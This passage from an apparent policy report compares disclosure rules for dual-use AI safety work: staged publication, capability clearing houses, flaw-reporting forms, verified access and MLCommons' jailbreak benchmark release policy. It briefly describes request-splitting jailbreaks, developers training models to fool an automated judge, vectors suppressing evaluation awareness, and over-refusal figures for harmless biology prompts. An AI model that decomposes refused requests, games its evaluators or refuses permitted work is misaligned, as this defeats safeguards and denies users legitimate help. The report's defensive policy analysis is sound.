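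| Revealing and acting tools | No general distinction; fine-tuning can be part of an evaluation | No distinction between tools, but fine-tuning counts towards the threshold and evaluation does not | No distinction |

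## Rules graded by component, recipient and time

The revised controls on intrusion software depend on who receives knowledge and why. Researchers and policy groups have proposed similar rules for AI, which would treat a tool differently depending on which part of it someone wants to release, to whom, and when.

### Staged publication

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan treat publication as a series of steps, each with a larger audience than the last. They suggest that researchers can send a private document to a few people they trust, post on a forum such as LessWrong, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Work that might greatly advance capabilities would go only to the trusted group at first, while low-risk work would go to everyone.

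A researcher can widen the audience for a document later but cannot narrow it again, because readers may have saved the document or may remember the method. Audiences are also hard to control. Nanda's study of grokking reached many academic researchers after a Twitter thread about it spread widely. Anyone who posts on a specialist forum should therefore allow for many more readers than the forum has.

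Keeping work within a trusted group has drawbacks. The group usually excludes newcomers, and academics need publications for their careers. Hobbhahn and Chan also point out that people check and explain their work more carefully when they expect to publish it. Casper would often avoid research that is too risky to publish, and wants anyone who does it to have no financial stake in the results. But researchers sometimes discover that a result is risky only after they have it, so they still need a procedure for handling such results.

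One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* objected to singling out interpretability. The commenter saw no reason for general caution about the field, but accepted delaying publication of any finding that its authors strongly suspect would advance capabilities.

Evaluators can also set the release date in advance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes letting them withhold test items for a set period, such as one evaluation cycle, if they document the schedule beforehand. Choosing the date before anyone knows the scores makes it harder to postpone an embarrassing release.

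### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A small group of researchers can keep evidence of a dangerous capability secret, but they can't do defensive work such as repairing a power grid. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a formal channel for reporting evidence that a model has a capability that threatens public safety. "Finders", such as developers, contracted evaluators and independent researchers, would report the evidence to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them, such as government agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

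In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator sends the report to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which verifies the evaluation and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its own security. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

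This story is invented and everything goes well in it, but it shows how such a delay differs from the delay after someone finds a software flaw. The developer may have nothing to repair in the model, so defenders use the time to strengthen whatever the model could attack. Their time runs out when attackers get a model with the same capability by stealing it, using an open release or training their own, so if rivals will catch up in three months, secrecy gives defenders about three months.

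O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies worried about liability to report so much that they overwhelm the coordinator, and companies unsure of their legal protection to report too little. The proposal took its own definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

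IAPS limits the proposal to American companies, law and government. A shorter memo published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would place the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. Biology would need more preparation than computer security because, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks.

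### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Most flaws in AI models are less serious than a new ability to attack infrastructure, and the people who most need to know about them are usually those who can fix them. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities. One difficulty is that the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but a company that receives a report has little commercial reason to warn its competitors.

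In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they consulted did not know about the existing channels. The team also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

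Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting AI flaws that produces one report for many recipients. The person reporting first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. They complete at least six fields, then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system keeps no central store of reports, which would be a target for attackers. Any recipient could still leak a flaw that the others have not yet repaired. Security researchers have tried early versions, but nobody has measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

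### Access for verified users

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes grading access to a model's answers by who is asking. In his example, a vaccine researcher and someone designing a virus to escape immunity could use the same words to ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker can also split a request that a model would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions like this one.

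Under Wybitul's scheme, a company sorts sensitive subjects into categories and chooses a check for each. In his example, basic biology needs no check, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. A classifier examines the model's output, and the company can withhold the answer if the user lacks permission for that category. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but a virologist would face the requirement constantly.

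Legitimate researchers might welcome such a scheme, because verification could give them a way past refusals of harmless requests. In BioTIER, the test of refusals in biology, Marshall and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users, the highest rate of any model tested. It also refused about 24% of the harmless prompts, mostly ones close to the boundary of what is dangerous.

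A certificate requirement at one company adds little protection for information that another model gives to anyone. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts in at least four of ten attempts. An answer counted if it contained the substance requested, even if it was inaccurate or unusable, so the figure overstates the practical help.

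### MLCommons' release policy

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark combines several kinds of graded disclosure rules. Maple and colleagues made separate disclosure decisions for each part of the benchmark and each level of detail in the results.

| Part | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts, code, and which attack they applied to which request |
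| Automated judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, instructions and decision thresholds |
| Results for each system | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Results pooled across systems | By hazard and by type of attack | The records behind them |

MLCommons keeps the prompts, answers, human ratings and scores so that independent reviewers can check the published results. The benchmark has had little independent scrutiny so far. The only review that Maple and colleagues mention covered the attack software, and an MLCommons member organisation carried it out.

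The judge's details are secret because a developer that knew exactly how the judge worked could train a model to satisfy it without making the model safer.

#### Treating release as irreversible

Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could cause rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has a lawful purpose. It also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

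Irreversibility can favour delay even when publication looks worthwhile. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for five years, with a 2% chance of enabling harm worth 1,000 units. The expected value of publishing now is:

5 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 30

If a year of review could reliably show whether the release is dangerous, waiting would be worth more, despite the lost year:

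0.98 × 4 × 10 = 39.2

But if the review revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 4 × 10 − 20 = 20, so delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to find out more. Judging by the worst realistic harm avoids estimating the 2%, which nobody can do well, but it could lead to too much secrecy where the harm is very unlikely.

#### Waiting for margins of error

MLCommons gave the closest scrutiny to indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. For weapons, it does not expect to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, because child safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. A severe harm does not always call for secrecy, because defenders may be able to use the details.

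A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. Version 1.0 of its benchmark can't provide those margins, so MLCommons withholds each system's separate results for all eleven hazards, including the less dangerous ones.

Part of the problem is that each hazard has only 24 original requests. If a system gave unsafe answers to three of the 24, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. Rewriting the same requests with many attacks produces more answers, but the answers are not independent.

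The automated judge is a bigger problem. When MLCommons compared it with human ratings, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. If they did, even a perfectly safe system would have 37.9% of its answers flagged, but the reported average under attack was 18.65%. The judge's accuracy must vary with the kind of answer, so nobody can simply correct a system's score for the judge's errors.

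MLCommons does publish an overall result for each system, based on the same judge. That result uses all 264 requests, and the grades compare every system with a common reference, which should cancel part of the error. Making publication depend on accuracy could become an excuse for permanent secrecy, but MLCommons has made this less likely by publishing the error rates and explaining what has to improve.

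### Three rules applied to five tools

The comparison in this subsection is the author's own analysis. It considers three disclosure rules in simplified form:

- By kind of tool: publish revealing tools and restrict acting tools.
- By component: publish methods, software and results, but restrict test items, attack material, and trained models or vectors.
- By added help: publish unless the release would make an attack materially easier than it already is.

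| Item | By kind of tool | By component | By added help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's training recipe | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| A library of features for an open-weight model | Publish | Publish the method; restrict the trained autoencoders | Publish |
| A bank of biological weapons questions | Publish | Publish the results; restrict questions and answers | Restrict questions and answers, and any result that points to a gap in safeguards |
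| A cyber test for AI agents | Publish | Publish the software; restrict the tasks | Publish tasks based on widely patched flaws; restrict the rest |
| Steering vectors that suppress evaluation awareness | Restrict | Publish the method; restrict the vectors | Publish for open-weight models |

The rules fully agree only on the probe's recipe, which gives little help to anyone who cannot already alter a model's internals.

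The component rule is too strict for the library of features. As with Gemma Scope, restricting the trained autoencoders would obstruct academic research but barely hinder an attacker.

The rule based on the kind of tool works worst for the weapons questions. A test counts as a revealing tool, so the answers would be released along with everything else. The other two rules avoid this but differ on results. For example, most of the 52 models tested in BioTIER answered every prompt on one of its highest-risk subjects. Marshall and colleagues reported this gap but did not name the subject, for safety. Under a rule that required publishing all results, attackers would have learned what to ask about.

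*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, takes a similar approach. Its developers left out the prompt for a task called "Screening Evasion". They defended publishing the benchmark partly by arguing that its tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature, which is an argument about how much help publication would add.

For the cyber test, the component rule would restrict even tasks based on old flaws that nearly everyone has patched. The added-help rule separates these from tasks that would give someone a working attack on current systems. None of the three rules would have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because preventing those requires rules on containment.

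For the steering vectors, the rule by kind of tool is the strictest, which is the reverse of the usual result. That rule would make it harder for outsiders to repeat an important safety check. The component rule would protect very little, since anyone with an open-weight model and the published method could compute the vectors. For a closed model, the developer could give the vectors only to evaluators who work on its own servers.

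The added-help rule makes the fewest errors on these five items, but they are deliberately awkward cases, so they do not show how often each rule would fail on ordinary releases. The rule also depends on a prediction about what attackers can already do, which may be wrong. The component rule needs less expertise, and most of its errors here are unnecessary restrictions, which can be lifted later.

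A combination would work better than any one of the three alone. Developers would publish methods and software by default. Before releasing test items, attack material, trained models or vectors, or results that expose a gap in safeguards, they would assess how much extra help these would give someone intending harm. They would also assess any method that effectively gave instructions for an attack. Evaluators could withhold even harmless test items until they retire them, to keep the test useful.

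### Objections to gatekeeping

Any rule that depends on the recipient gives someone the power to choose recipients. Under staged publication, researchers choose people they know. MLCommons controls access to its own evidence. The contributors to its benchmark include a Google DeepMind employee, and two of the eight tested systems are Google's. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want a say in who reviews the work, although this overlap is not evidence of bias. Gatekeepers could publish their criteria, answer requests within a fixed time, give reasons for refusals, and allow appeals to someone with no stake in the result. These measures would reduce favouritism but would not stop a trusted person from leaking material. It is hard to judge someone's intentions from a credential such as a biosafety certificate, which shows only that they have training.

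Developers could also use security as an excuse to hide bad results. The best protection is to separate the overall result from the dangerous details, as MLCommons does. A developer could then keep its weapons questions secret without concealing how the model performed on them. Maple and colleagues want verification to rest on stored evidence and independent review rather than the developer's word alone.

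Letting developers refuse publication would weaken this protection, because those with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse, and the published average would look too favourable. MLCommons' policy allows some refusals. All eight systems were open-weight, so their developers could refuse only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. A stricter policy would at least name every system whose developer refused.

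The objection about small and foreign researchers is harder to answer. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries do not offer the necessary certificates, and suggests manual approval for people who can't get them. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and warn that smaller developers may struggle to adopt machine-readable reports. Excluding these researchers can also make testing worse, because someone who speaks a less common language may be the most likely to notice that a model's safeguards fail in that language.

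Gatekeepers can reduce the harm by offering partial access instead of only granting or refusing requests in full. The release plan for *BioDisclose*, for example, includes the scoring guide, analysis code and redacted prompt templates. A gatekeeper could also run an outsider's analysis on the restricted data and return only the totals. Both options require staff time, which a small evaluator may not have.

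Staff time is also the main difficulty with judging each release separately. MLCommons circulated preliminary results to its working group members and outside experts, and had child-safety experts on two continents review part of its approach. Few research teams could do this for every paper. Teams could use a short checklist to decide which releases need expert review, checking each one for hazardous answers, working attacks, an altered model, or results that reveal a gap in safeguards.

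Suppose researchers produce 1,000 releases a year, 20 of which are dangerous, and the checklist flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. Experts would then review 18 + 98 = 116 releases, but two dangerous ones would be released without review. A stricter checklist that flagged 95% of the dangerous releases and 30% of the others would miss only one, but experts would have to review 313. The extra reviews might well be worthwhile for biology, where a single mistake could be catastrophic, but probably not for interpretability studies of small open models.
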